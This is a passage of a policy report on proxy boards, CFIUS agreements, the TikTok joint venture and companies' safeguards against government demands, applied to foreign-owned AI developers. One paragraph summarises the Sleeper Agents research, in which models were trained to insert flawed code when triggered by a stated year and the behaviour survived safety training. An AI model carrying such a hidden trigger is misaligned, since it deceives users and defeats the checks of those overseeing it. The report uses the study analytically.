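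The special security agreement was a concession to foreign-owned contractors, which had criticised the stricter agreements. A Pentagon panel devised it in November 1983 to let the owner keep a minority of the board seats, according to *Defense Industrial Security* (1990), a statement by GAO, Congress's audit office. The Pentagon approved the first one in March 1984, after a British parent company had refused to give up its votes. The secretary of defense's staff considered the new agreement fully adequate, but the Army wrote in 1989 that it left foreign control "not negated, but rather accepted as a risk/hazard".

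Under a special security agreement, the government must decide that it is in the national interest before it gives the company Top Secret or similarly sensitive information. This limit has had many exceptions. When GAO's *Defense Industrial Security* (1996) examined the agreements again, 12 of the 33 companies with these agreements were working on at least 47 contracts that would normally have been closed to them.

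Proxy agreements and voting trusts are nearly identical, except that the owner transfers legal title to its shares in a voting trust and only the voting rights in a proxy agreement. GAO saw no difference in security, and officials said companies chose between them largely for tax reasons. Owners seem to prefer special security agreements, which let them keep a voice in the company. Between late 1989 and August 1994, the number of special security agreements rose from 20 to 33, while proxy agreements fell from 20 to 15 and voting trusts from eight to six.

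### How a proxy agreement works

The process usually starts when a foreign company buys a contractor that already has a clearance. Under eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, the federal rule for agencies that supervise contractors, the contractor can keep its clearance during negotiations if it bargains in good faith and nothing suggests that secrets are at risk.

The foreign owner then proposes three proxy holders for the government's approval. They must be US citizens who live in the United States and have had no previous involvement with the contractor, its affiliates or the owner. Each needs a security clearance as high as the contractor's. All three join the board, and only they may elect its other members.

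The owner can't easily remove the independent directors. In 1990 it could remove them only for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Today an owner must usually notify the government before removing one, according to Brower and Capito (2025) in *Navigating Foreign Ownership Mitigation in the Commercial Space Era*. The director may then complain to officials that the owner is trying to take improper control, so even an owner with a good reason may hesitate.

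The agreement can require the owner's consent for five kinds of decision:

- selling the company's assets, or a large part of them
- pledging its assets or shares as security for a debt
- merging or reorganising the company
- dissolving it
- filing for bankruptcy.

The proxy holders control everything else, including the budget, the products and the choice of chief executive. They may consult the owner within limits, although an earlier regulation prohibited this. The owner keeps its financial interest, but the company must be able to survive without the owner's money.

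The proxy holders and any cleared officers on the board form a government security committee. It makes sure the company follows the security rules, and it investigates and reports violations. Its main adviser is the facility security officer, an employee who handles day-to-day security. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, management needs the committee chairman's agreement to appoint or replace this officer.

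The company also writes detailed plans, and the government must approve the ones it requires before the agreement is final. A technology control plan keeps foreign employees and visitors away from information they aren't allowed to see, with measures such as special badges, escorts and separate work areas. An electronic communications plan separates the company's networks from its parent's and covers email servers, firewalls and remote administration. An affiliated operations plan lists the services the two companies share. A facilities location plan covers buildings, because the company generally can't share an address with its parent.

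For an AI developer, the communications plan may matter more than the board. If the parent's engineers can log in to the computers that hold the weights, they can copy the weights without controlling any board votes.

Every year the committee's chairman sends the government a report on how the company has carried out the agreement. The report must describe any breach, deliberate or accidental, and any change in ownership or key managers. Officials then meet the committee to discuss what is working. The agreement expires after five years, which gives the government a regular chance to ask for different terms.

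### What the auditors found

GAO's 1996 audit is the most detailed public study of how these agreements work in practice. The auditors chose 14 of the companies involved to get a mix of owners, agreements and types of secret information, so the results may not represent the other companies. The auditors interviewed managers and trustees (a term they also used for proxy holders and outside directors) and read board minutes, visitor logs and international telephone bills.

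Trustees seemed actively involved at only two of the companies. At six, their supervision ranged from limited to almost nonexistent. They received between $1,500 and $75,000 a year, usually for attending four meetings. When officials suggested that trustees at two companies supervise more closely, some refused, saying they had held important positions in government and industry and that such detailed work was not their role.

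Several owners had kept considerable influence over companies with proxy agreements. The proxy holders had the votes, but the owners could still use money and contracts. One parent regularly reviewed its subsidiary's budget and strategic plan, and rejected a plan because it wanted more collaboration between the two companies. Another had lent its subsidiary more than the subsidiary was worth. A third company was, in its president's words, basically bankrupt, and it depended on banks owned by the government of its parent's country. A fourth could sell only to the US government under a distribution agreement with its owner.

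Ordinary business also created many opportunities for secrets to leak. One company with a proxy agreement recorded 1,912 telephone contacts with its owner's representatives in a year. Most of the calls were presumably harmless, but a trustee who attended four meetings a year could not have known whether they were.

The auditors found some clear breaches. At one company, an employee of the foreign parent helped with a computer system for the B-2 bomber. The work involved export-controlled information, which the company had no licence to share with a foreigner. At another, a proxy holder had concealed that he had been a director of a joint venture with the company's foreign owner. The government concluded that he was ineligible, but he stayed on and became the company's part-time chief executive for about $272,000 a year. When investigators looked into possible violations there, the proxy holders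 refused to let them interview employees without company supervision.

None of this proves that classified information reached a foreign owner, and GAO did not try to find out whether it had. But GAO did report that at least one owner's government was willing to steal information. In the late 1980s an allied country's intelligence service recruited agents in the European offices of three American computer and electronics firms, apparently to help a struggling company at home. That company also owned an American contractor that had a proxy agreement and did Top Secret work. The spies may have targeted other firms because the proxy agreement kept them out of the contractor, or they may have targeted the contractor too without being discovered.

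Later audits concentrated on whether the government knew which companies needed an agreement. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2005) examined 27 case files and found that the Pentagon relied on companies to report their own foreign ties. One contractor took 21 months to report a subcontract with a foreign company. Another hired a foreign president, which officials discovered on its website nine months later. Two companies had operated under foreign owners without an agreement, one for two months and the other for at least six. The Pentagon didn't know the total number of companies with agreements, counting all types. It still said that its process was adequate and rejected seven of the eight recommendations outright.

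The government's checks have since improved. It began reviewing every applicant's Standard Form 328 instead of only those that declared a foreign tie. In fiscal year 2012 it reviewed forms from more than 1,500 companies and found that about 9 per cent of those applying for a clearance had unreported foreign ties, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Assessment of DoD Processes in Support of Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014). By then more than 350 companies had mitigation agreements. GAO's *Protecting Classified Information* (2018) reported that the Pentagon had carried out 13 of 16 earlier recommendations on contractor security, but that officials had been unable to review about 60 per cent of cleared facilities in 2016.

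Staffing remains a problem. DCSA oversees more than 12,500 facilities but completed 4,634 security reviews in fiscal year 2025, according to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026). It recorded 815 violations, mostly classified information found on unclassified systems. These figures cover all cleared contractors, so they don't show whether those with proxy boards do better or worse. DCSA considers it a key risk for a facility under foreign influence to go more than 18 months without a review.

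There is very little public evidence that the agreements work. In 1990 security officials told GAO that they knew of no compromise of classified information under a special security agreement. That is mildly reassuring, but the oldest of these agreements was only six years old, and later audits give little reason to think officials would have noticed a careful leak. There is also no good comparison group, because a foreign-controlled company without an agreement normally can't hold classified information. Proxy agreements probably stop most open orders from an owner, but it is much less certain that they stop quiet ones.

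### A foreign-owned AI developer

Suppose a French company owns all of an American lab, which trains its models in Texas and sells them worldwide, including in France. The lab has signed a proxy agreement so that it can do Top Secret work. The French government tells the parent company to make the lab comply with each of the three demands.

| Demand | Would the proxy board block it? | What France could still try |
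|---|---|---|
| Alter the model | Yes, if it comes through the parent | Rules for models sold in France; pressure through the parent's loans or contracts |
| Hand over weights or data | Yes, if the networks are really separate | Searching servers in France; pressing staff who live there |
| Disable the service | Yes, for the lab as a whole | Blocking the service in France; slowly cutting off the lab's funding |

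The proxy board's main strength is that the parent can truthfully say it is unable to obey, because it has no votes to change the lab's policy or replace its chief executive. Punishing the parent would therefore achieve little, unless France hoped that the proxy holders would give in to save it. The proxy holders would also have to report any breach of the agreement to the US government, which makes a secret approach riskier.

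Protecting a model's weights is harder than preventing a change of policy. At two contractors with special security agreements, the foreign owners used lawful export licences to make the companies share unclassified technology against their managers' wishes. One contractor later competed for an Army contract against its owner, which was using the contractor's own technology. A proxy board would have had the power to refuse such transfers. But the technology control plan mainly concerns classified and export-controlled information, and the weights of an ordinary commercial model may be neither. An assessor should therefore check that the agreement names the weights.

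The French government could also put financial pressure on the lab. A lab that needs tens of billions of dollars for chips may want to borrow against its assets, and the parent can refuse consent. This wouldn't get France anything within days, but over a year or two it could leave the lab with too little computing power to compete, or willing to accept a loan with conditions. Few leading labs could easily meet the requirement to be financially independent of their investors.

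The protection also depends on which company signs. Brower and Capito suggest that a foreign owner consider moving its classified business into a separate subsidiary, so that the agreement covers only that part. This can be sensible for a satellite maker. If an AI lab did it, the subsidiary might only install models that another company had trained, and France could have the models altered before the subsidiary received them. The assessor needs to find out which legal entity trains the model, holds the weights and approves new versions.

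If the lab had its headquarters in Paris and only its American sales office had a proxy board, the agreement would give almost no protection, because the French government could give orders directly to the people who make the model.

### Why a proxy board can't resist Washington

The US government approves the proxy holders, grants their clearances and meets them every year. Every agreement must state what the government can do if the company breaches it. If no fix is acceptable, officials can end the company's access to classified work.

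The proxy holders' duties also favour the government. Brower and Capito write that proxy holders must put what they believe to be the best interests of US national security ahead of those of the company and its shareholders. The DoD Inspector General describes outside directors under a special security agreement as acting "on the government's behalf".

If Anthropic had been foreign-owned, with a proxy board, when Hegseth made his demand in February, three people who needed the Pentagon's approval to keep their positions would have had to decide whether to defy the Pentagon. They could lawfully have refused to sign the contract, and might have argued that unreliable autonomous weapons were bad for national security. But an owner who wanted them to refuse couldn't have instructed them to. In June they would have had to obey the export order like any other board.

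A proxy agreement may make a company easier to compel. The communications plan includes a detailed diagram of the company's networks, so officials may learn where the weights are and who can reach them. The directors all have clearances, so the government can show them a classified demand that they aren't allowed to discuss with the owner. It can also try to revoke a proxy holder's clearance, and proxy holders can't serve without one. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that nobody has a right to a clearance, and judges rarely question clearance decisions.

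Proxy holders don't always do what the government wants. In the 1990s, one company's proxy holders obstructed investigators, citing their duty to the company. However, a senior Pentagon official found that they had violated the company's security agreement, so a board that resisted in the same way would give the government a reason to act against it.

A contractor's best protection may be that the government needs its product. In a case GAO described in 1990, several military commands said they couldn't perform some missions if they had to replace a foreign-owned supplier, and the Air Force sponsored a more lenient agreement for it than some other officials wanted. But the supplier's bargaining power came from its product, and it would have had that power without any agreement.

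### Could someone else enforce the agreement?

Existing American rules give other governments only a small role. A foreign-owned company that won't accept a mitigation agreement can sometimes get limited access to classified information for a single contract. This normally requires a security agreement between the United States and the owner's country, but the US government can waive that condition in extraordinary circumstances. The government of the owner's country has no vote on what the company does.

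An American lab could try to reverse the arrangement by giving proxy holders in, say, the Netherlands a veto over changes to the models it supplies to Europe. Dutch courts could enforce the veto against people and property in the Netherlands, but they couldn't stop engineers in California from obeying an American order. Similarly, the Dutch minister couldn't enforce his decisions at Nexperia's factory in China.

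The veto would be stronger if a Dutch subsidiary could run its own copy of the model without headquarters, because an American order could then do little more than cut off new versions. But the Dutch government could compel the subsidiary instead, and the United States could use export controls to stop the weights from leaving. This arrangement is therefore easiest to set up while relations are good.

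A US court can block an unlawful order, but it won't set aside a valid one just because a company promised its customers it would resist. A promise from the US government would offer more protection. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable for breaking its contracts with savings banks after Congress changed the law. The remedy was money, and courts generally can't force the government to perform such a contract. A similar promise to a lab might make officials hesitate to order a long shutdown, but it would do little to help the lab after its weights had been transferred.

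The nearest precedent for a treaty body is probably the joint committee that supervises Urenco, a uranium enrichment company. Under a 1970 treaty, Britain, the Netherlands and Germany each have a vote on the committee, which must agree unanimously on matters such as transferring the technology to other countries. A treaty on AI could require the same unanimity before anyone changed a shared model or released its weights. But each of Urenco's founding governments contributed technology and has an enrichment plant on its own soil, so each has something the others would miss. The United States has much less reason to give its allies a veto over models that its own companies already make. Even if it did, the treaty body could only object afterwards to an order that took effect the same evening, unless it had some control over the weights or the computers.

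## CFIUS agreements and how they have held up

The Pentagon's agreements with foreign-owned contractors cover only companies that do classified work. When a foreign investor buys into an AI developer that does none, CFIUS can still insist on its own mitigation agreement, called a national security agreement. The closest precedent for an AI model is TikTok, the video app created by the Chinese company ByteDance. Its trained algorithm, which engineers constantly update, decides what each user sees. The US government rejected a very detailed agreement because it didn't think anyone could check compliance, but in 2026 it accepted an arrangement with many of the same parts.

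### What the companies promise

In its report to Congress for 2025, CFIUS lists the terms it used that year, many of which restrict access. A company may have to separate its networks from the investor's, keep certain equipment in the United States, and get the government's consent before it moves stored data. It may also have to appoint a government-approved security officer or director and limit its staff's communications with the investor. In stricter cases, a proxy board takes over the investor's votes.

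The company must report actual and suspected violations. Officials can inspect its offices, interview staff, examine its systems and require outside audits.

Some agreements also guarantee supplies to the US government for a set period, or give it rights if the company leaves a line of business. A lab that had signed such a term could not simply have given up the Pentagon's business in February, as Anthropic was prepared to do.

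With a few exceptions, the law requires CFIUS to keep confidential even the fact that companies have asked for a review. An assessor should therefore record "unknown" rather than "none found" unless the lab itself discloses an agreement.

### Monitoring and penalties

At the end of 2025, CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions. It had adopted measures for 25 of the deals filed that year, about 12 per cent. It cleared 15 of these with an agreement, and most of the others were abandoned or involved temporary protections.

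Officials made 40 site visits, roughly half the 79 they made in 2024, according to the law firm Pillsbury. At that rate, the average agreement would get a visit about once every six years, though officials presumably visit riskier companies more often. Gaps in government funding, which paused CFIUS review deadlines for more than 120 days in total, may explain part of the drop.

CFIUS has published these as its largest penalties:

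| Penalty | Year | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| $60 million | 2024 | T-Mobile failed to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and to report some of it promptly |
| $18 million | 2024 | Companies failed to move sensitive assets into a protected subsidiary |
| $8.5 million | 2024 | Majority shareholders removed all the independent directors |
| $1.25 million | 2024 | A company's filing contained forged documents and signatures |
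| $1 million | 2018 | A company repeatedly breached its agreement, for example by not setting up security policies |

T-Mobile, whose largest shareholder is German, signed its agreement in 2018 as part of its merger with Sprint. The company said technical problems had affected a few law enforcement requests for information (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). The fine was the largest in CFIUS's history, but it came to less than seven hours of the company's revenue.

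The delay in enforcement is more worrying for anyone applying the method to AI. T-Mobile's violations ran from August 2020 to June 2021, CFIUS first gave notice of a penalty in 2023, and the public learned of it in August 2024. An AI developer would have replaced its models several times by then.

The $8.5 million case shows that owners can remove the people who are supposed to restrain them. The removals left the security director's post vacant and the security committee defunct. CFIUS was also investigating whether the same company had improperly transferred intellectual property to outsiders, which is much easier to hide than a vacant post.

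CFIUS's power to reopen a deal is a bigger threat than a fine. After a serious breach, it can withdraw its clearance and start a new review, which may lead to new conditions or a forced sale. It can also ask a court for an injunction. In the $18 million case, the foreign buyer agreed to sell its interest in the subsidiary.

CFIUS issued six penalties in about 18 months up to August 2024, three times as many as between 1975 and 2022, according to Insurance Journal's *T-Mobile Fined $60 Million Over Unauthorized Data Access* (2024). CFIUS's report for 2025 discloses none. The administration also wants fewer open-ended agreements and, in its February 2025 policy, prefers "concrete actions that companies can complete within a specific time", as quoted by the law firm A&O Shearman. Such actions suit a company that has to sell a building near a naval base, but they suit an AI developer badly because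 a completed inspection covers only the models that existed at the time.

### What Project Texas offered

ByteDance bought Musical.ly, an app popular with American teenagers, in 2017 and merged it into TikTok without first notifying CFIUS. In August 2020 Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. ByteDance sued, and the two sides later put the case on hold to negotiate an agreement. TikTok called its plan Project Texas, after the home state of the cloud company Oracle.

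The August 2022 draft of TikTok's agreement with CFIUS was about 90 pages long. A new American subsidiary, with directors approved by the government, would control the data of US users. Oracle would store the data, inspect the source code and build the app from the code it had inspected, so that ByteDance couldn't substitute another version. If TikTok broke certain promises, the government could have the app shut down in the United States. TikTok said it had spent more than $2 billion on the plan, much of which it carried out without waiting for a signature.

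Officials decided this was not enough, and in early 2023 they told ByteDance to sell, partly because there was so much code to review. Markey (2026), a Democratic senator who opposed banning TikTok, cites a Justice Department official's sworn statement that the app's algorithms came to about two billion lines, which Oracle expected to take three years to review. Reviewers would have had to check 1.8 million lines a day while ByteDance kept writing more.

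The official also argued that no review could show whether a feature "would be used for benign commercial ends, not malicious ones". This objection would apply even if the code were short, because the same code can promote whatever keeps people watching or whatever suits Beijing, depending on the settings and training data.

ByteDance's engineers in China would also have kept developing the algorithm and receiving some data. Patrick Spaulding Ryan, who led TikTok's security compliance until June 2022, told Fortune (2024) that employees routinely shared American users' data on internal messaging and project software that ByteDance controlled. He said everyone was watching the front door, but "the way to access the network is through employees". Ryan left before TikTok had finished building Project Texas, so his account doesn't prove that the finished system would have leaked. But it shows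 why separate servers are not enough when people on both sides work together every day. In December 2022 ByteDance confirmed that its employees had obtained journalists' data.

### What the courts held

In April 2024 Congress prohibited American companies from distributing or hosting TikTok unless ByteDance gave up control of the app's American operations. TikTok argued in court that Project Texas would have protected the public with less damage to free speech.

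The D.C. Circuit rejected this on 6 December 2024. The judges deferred to officials who said they couldn't monitor the agreement adequately and didn't trust ByteDance to honour it. The government had no specific evidence that China had made TikTok manipulate what Americans saw, but the court accepted its prediction that TikTok "would try to comply" if Beijing asked.

On 17 January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on narrower grounds. It held that the risk to the personal data of 170 million users justified the law, and did not decide whether the fear of manipulated videos would have been enough. The decision is therefore a better precedent for a law about foreign access to a chatbot's stored conversations than for one about foreign influence over its answers.

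### The 2026 joint venture

The law allowed one extension of up to 90 days, on conditions that included binding agreements for a sale. Trump postponed enforcement five times, for about a year in all. *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok* (Rozenshtein, 2025) discusses the letters in which the attorney general gave Apple, Google and Oracle a legal rationale for continuing to work with TikTok. Since the fines could in theory have reached $850 billion, these companies relied heavily on the president's goodwill.

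On 22 January 2026 TikTok announced that a new joint venture had taken over its American app. Oracle, the American investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX each own 15 per cent. ByteDance keeps 19.9 per cent, just below the law's 20 per cent limit.

| Part of the business | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| American users' data | The joint venture, in Oracle's cloud |
| Recommendation algorithm | ByteDance owns it; the joint venture licenses it and retrains it on American data |
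| Content moderation | The joint venture |
| Advertising, marketing and online shopping | ByteDance's American subsidiaries |
| Board | Americans hold a majority; the chief executive of ByteDance's global TikTok business has a seat |

Gordon (2026), in *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*, observes that the deal closely resembles what ByteDance had proposed years earlier. The change of ownership is still an improvement. Under Project Texas, ByteDance would have owned the American subsidiary. Now an order from Beijing to ByteDance doesn't bind the venture's managers, and ByteDance can't replace them.

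The algorithm is the deal's weak point. China put this kind of technology under export control in 2020, so ByteDance needed Beijing's permission to sell it, which is probably one reason ByteDance only licensed it to the American business. The 2024 law forbids "any cooperation with respect to the operation of a content recommendation algorithm" between the two. Trump determined that the deal complied, but Markey says the licence is exactly the kind of relationship Congress meant to end.

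In May Markey asked the venture whether ByteDance had handed over one copy of the code or would keep supplying new versions. If it handed over one copy, the venture controls what Americans see, and ByteDance's influence will fade as the venture's engineers change the code. If new versions keep coming from China, the venture has to inspect each of them, which was the problem in 2022. TikTok told the D.C. Circuit in 2024 that new engineers would need years to learn the code well enough to maintain it. It was arguing against a forced sale and had reason to exaggerate, but if the claim is even partly true, the venture will need ByteDance's help for a while.

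The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's legal advisers, was more favourable. It concluded in July that ByteDance no longer "developed" the American app, because the venture was retraining the app's most important component. In August the White House budget office told federal agencies that it had lifted the ban on TikTok on government devices (Vought, *Rescission of M-23-13*, 2026). The opinion took its facts about the venture's safeguards from a letter by the venture's own general counsel. The Justice Department had told a court in 2024, before the ownership changed, that even a full review of the code could not settle its doubts, and the code was no easier to check in 2026.

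The letter states that ByteDance staff outside the venture may not "directly" access American data. A former ByteDance employee has since joined a lawsuit against the deal as John Doe. Tan, Reid and Doe (2026), in *Procedural Motions (1) for Leave to File Amended Petition*, allege that the venture's data scientists write database queries with ByteDance staff, some of them in China, and often send them the results. Both accounts could be true, because the alleged access is indirect. The plaintiffs are a laid-off worker and two shareholders in TikTok's competitors, and no court has tested their claims. On 20 July the D.C. Circuit referred the government's motion to dismiss the case to a merits panel, according to Vamshidhar and Ligon (2026), in *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*.

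The plaintiffs also say the White House told a rival group, which had offered $20 billion against the winners' $14 billion, that the government would choose the buyer. Trump said publicly that he was happy to have helped save TikTok, and thanked President Xi for approving the deal. An assessor should therefore record that the American government gained influence over TikTok while reducing China's.

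### The golden share in U.S. Steel

The American government gained lasting control much more openly at U.S. Steel. President Biden blocked the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel in January 2025. Trump ordered a new CFIUS review and approved the sale in June, on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement and give the government a single share with special powers (a "golden share").

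The government's share in U.S. Steel pays nothing, but the company needs the president's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, shift production or jobs abroad, cut its promised investments, or close certain plants before agreed dates. The government can also appoint a director. Trump holds the consent rights while he is president, and they then pass to the Treasury and Commerce departments. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the share as perpetual.

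The share had an effect within three months. In September 2025 U.S. Steel told workers at Granite City, Illinois, that it would stop processing steel slabs there but keep paying them. Lutnick reportedly warned the chief executive that Trump would use the share to prevent this, and the company reversed its decision.

CFIUS reviewed the Nippon Steel deal because of a foreign owner's influence, but the remedy gave the president a veto over ordinary business decisions. Most of the powers it granted have little to do with anything the Japanese government might want. Supporters can point out that Nippon Steel accepted the terms freely and that the alternative was no sale.

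A similar share in an AI developer could require the president's consent before the company withdrew a model, moved weights abroad or tightened its terms of use. Anthropic would then have found it much harder to refuse the demand it rejected in February. China already uses small stakes this way. According to Legis1, a firm backed by China's internet regulator owns 1 per cent of a ByteDance company that holds licences to some of the group's core technology in China, and has a seat on its board. The 5 per cent threshold on the contractors' form would miss both kinds of stake, so the assessor must rely on the question about who can veto decisions.

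### Which terms can anyone check?

| Promise | What an outside monitor can check | What the monitor has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Data and weights stay in the country | Server locations, network traffic | That staff don't pass on results by other means |
| Only authorised people have access | Permissions and login records | That those people take no outside instructions |
| Independent directors oversee security | Names, attendance, vacant seats | That they ask hard questions |
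| The company runs the version that inspectors reviewed | Fingerprints of the files | That the inspectors understood what they reviewed |
| Nobody has tampered with the model's behaviour | Answers to test questions | Behaviour that the tests don't trigger |
| The company reports every breach | Breaches that come to light in other ways | All the rest |

The public can check very little of this. Anyone can look up who publishes an app, and Tan, Reid and Doe note that Apple's and Google's stores still named a ByteDance subsidiary as TikTok's publisher in March, though that alone doesn't show who controls the code. CFIUS once fined a company $990,000 because its website twice failed to mention its foreign owner, a breach any customer could have spotted.

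AI models make the hardest promises even harder to keep. Nobody can read a model's weights the way an engineer, given enough time, can read source code. Retraining a model may also leave hidden behaviour in place. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, deliberately trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, though training a new model from scratch presumably would have. A company that licenses a foreign model and retrains it, as the TikTok venture does with its algorithm, therefore shouldn't assume that it has removed everything the original owner put there.

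Frequent updates also force a choice between speed and care. Markey imagines ByteDance sending a harmful change disguised as an urgent security fix. The venture would have to release it unexamined or leave users exposed. AI developers face this choice regularly. In June, Anthropic needed a new classifier to bring Fable 5 back online, and had one ready in under three weeks. An agreement that required a long inspection of every change would have kept the model offline longer, and one that exempted urgent fixes would have let the classifier through uninspected.

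If a developer releases a new model every three months, a yearly audit will cover one version in four, probably after customers have started using it. The agreement therefore has to regulate how the company makes and releases models, as well as the models themselves. It could require the developer to log the code and data for each training run, to have named people in the home country approve each release, and to give an outside monitor each model's fingerprint before any customer gets the model. The monitor could then establish who changed what and when, even if it couldn't tell what every change does.

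In the assessment table, such an agreement justifies a noticeably lower rating for a foreign owner's power to obtain the weights, if someone inspects the networks. It should lower the rating for secret alterations only a little. The home government's ratings should stay the same, or go up if the agreement gives it a veto or a way to shut the service down.

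## Safeguards technology companies have used against government demands

The agreements that CFIUS negotiates protect a government from a foreign owner, so a company that wants to protect its customers from governments has to devise its own safeguards. Email, messaging, cloud and payment companies were doing this long before companies sold access to chatbots. Companies have used some of these safeguards against real government demands, and the outcomes are a better guide to how well the safeguards work than the companies' own descriptions.

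### Holding nothing to hand over

The messaging app Signal encrypts each message on the sender's phone, and only the recipient's phone can decrypt it. The organisation behind it also avoids keeping most of the records that other services collect, such as contacts and call logs. In 2016 a federal grand jury in Virginia demanded account information for two phone numbers, one of which had no account. For the other number, Signal had only the time the user opened the account and the date it last connected to Signal's servers, which lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union provided on Signal's behalf (ACLU, *Open Whisper Documents*, 2016).

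A grand jury in Washington later requested only those two facts for 37 phone numbers, apparently because investigators had learned what Signal could provide. Signal (2026) reports that seven of the accounts did not exist and that it held nothing for the relevant period on another 24. The government received dates for the other six. Signal's *Government Requests* lists eight demands between 2016 and November 2026, but the total may be higher because courts can forbid Signal to mention a demand.

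Holding little data protects a company because a subpoena or a warrant for records covers only what the company has. This would be weaker protection against a law that can make a company start collecting data, as British and Australian capability notices may. It also doesn't keep a service available, since a government can block the service without obtaining users' messages, as Russia did with Signal in August 2024.

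The email service Lavabit promised privacy too, but it held the keys to its users' encrypted traffic. According to the Fourth Circuit's appeal ruling *In re* (2014), a judge ordered Lavabit on 28 June 2013 to let the FBI record whom one customer was emailing, and when, but not what the messages contained. A mistake in redacting the court papers later revealed that the customer was Edward Snowden. Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, eventually let the FBI connect its device, but the traffic was encrypted and the device could not pick out Snowden's. Lavabit used the same five pairs of keys for all of its roughly 400,000 users, so any key that exposed his traffic would also expose everyone else's.

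Levison offered to collect the data himself for $2,000 and deliver it after 60 days. The government refused because it wanted the data in real time and couldn't have checked his work. When the court ordered him to hand over the keys by 2 August, he supplied them as an 11-page printout in tiny, largely illegible type. The court then imposed a penalty of $5,000 a day. Two days later he gave the FBI usable keys and shut the company down.

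His resistance deprived investigators of about six weeks of data, and he lost his business as a result. The appeals court upheld the finding of contempt, but Just Security's *Fourth Circuit Upholds Contempt Against Lavabit* explains that the court never decided whether the government may demand such keys, because Lavabit had failed to raise its main arguments in the lower court. Levison had attended the first hearing without a lawyer. An AI developer has better lawyers, but if it hasn't prepared its arguments before an order arrives, it could forfeit them too.

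Lavabit's design also made a single order much more damaging. The trial judge accepted that the keys would technically let the government read every customer's traffic, but thought it reasonable to trust the government not to. An assessor should therefore ask how many customers' conversations one key or one administrator's login would expose.

### Moving data abroad

In December 2013, American investigators got a warrant for the emails of a suspected drug trafficker. Microsoft found that the emails were stored only in Dublin and refused to retrieve them. It lost twice in court and agreed to a finding of contempt so that it could appeal, according to the US Supreme Court's *United States v. Microsoft Corp* (2018). In 2016, the appeals court sided with Microsoft, holding that the law on stored communications did not apply to data stored abroad.

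The government asked the Supreme Court to reverse this, but Congress acted first. The CLOUD Act of March 2018 requires a provider to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored. Prosecutors got a new warrant for the same emails, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case as moot in April. Storing the data in Ireland had delayed the government for more than four years. This safeguard failed because Microsoft could still retrieve the emails from the United States, so Congress only had to make that ability the legal test.

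Moving data worked better for a non-American company. Swift is a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury began sending subpoenas to Swift's American operating centre, which held copies of messages from around the world. Swift's board later approved a new centre in Switzerland. Swift's *Distributed messaging topology enables multiple processing zones* gives several reasons for the change, including capacity, cost and data protection. Since early 2010, Swift has stored messages between European countries only in Europe. The United States therefore lost its subpoena rights over them, according to AICGS (2011), an American institute for German studies.

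Washington then had to negotiate. The European Parliament rejected a first agreement, and a second took effect on 1 August 2010. It lets the US Treasury request data from Swift's European centre for use in counter-terrorism investigations. Swift's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program* notes that the agreement excludes payments within Europe's single euro payments area. Europol, the EU's police agency, has to verify each request before Swift sends anything. But in 2011 the body supervising Europol's handling of data found that Europol had approved every request, even though the written requests were too vague to verify properly. The move gave Europeans a say in the terms of access but did much less to reduce the access itself.

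Keeping its data and headquarters in Europe didn't protect Swift's customers from disconnection either. In March 2012 the EU ordered companies like Swift to stop serving Iranian banks under European sanctions, and Swift (2012) announced that as a Belgian company it had to comply. In November 2018 the pressure came from the United States, which had restored its own sanctions on Iran and told Swift that it might face sanctions itself if it kept serving the banks concerned. Reuters' *SWIFT Says Suspending Some Iranian Banks' Access to Messaging System* (2018) reports that Swift suspended some of them, even though the EU had tried to prevent this with a law against complying. Swift said only that it was protecting the stability of the financial system. It was subject to the European law, but it couldn't operate without access to American banks.

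An American AI developer is in Microsoft's position, so storing a copy of the weights in Dublin gives it little protection from the US government as long as staff in California can retrieve or delete that copy. A European developer could get some of Swift's protection for its data, but the US government could still threaten its supply of American chips.

Storing data abroad helps most when the government demanding it has no other leverage over the provider. Amazon's cloud company, AWS, told a French parliamentary inquiry that it began helping Ukraine within hours of the Russian invasion in February 2022. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026), it put more than ten petabytes of data from 42 Ukrainian public bodies out of reach of Russian strikes. Russia could have seized or destroyed servers in Kyiv, but it had no way to make Amazon hand over the data.

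### A local trustee in Germany

Microsoft tried another approach in Germany while the Irish case was still in court. In November 2015 Microsoft (2015) announced two data centres, in Magdeburg and Frankfurt, where T-Systems, a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, would act as trustee and control access to customers' data. Microsoft's staff could access the data only with the customer's permission, or with the trustee's permission and under its supervision. If an American court ordered Microsoft to produce a German customer's files, Microsoft could answer that it didn't control them.

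No court is known to have ruled on that answer. Microsoft stopped accepting new customers in August 2018, and its *Welcome to Azure Germany* gives 29 October 2021 as the closing date. Microsoft said in its 2018 announcement that customers' needs had shifted and that the cloud's isolation limited what it could offer them. Nextcloud, a German competitor, relayed a harsher account from the newspaper Handelsblatt, in which the service was overpriced, performed poorly and had lost Microsoft more than €100 million. Nextcloud had an interest in passing this on, but the two accounts agree that customers could have had the extra legal protection and mostly preferred the cheaper, fuller service.

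Nextcloud also noticed a weakness in the design. T-Systems controlled the data, but Microsoft wrote the software, and a government might have made Microsoft add a back door to it. A trustee for an AI model would have the same problem with every new version.

A safeguard that loses money is easy to abandon. An assessor should check how much each safeguard costs the developer, how many customers use it, and how much notice the developer must give before withdrawing it.

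### Promises to fight

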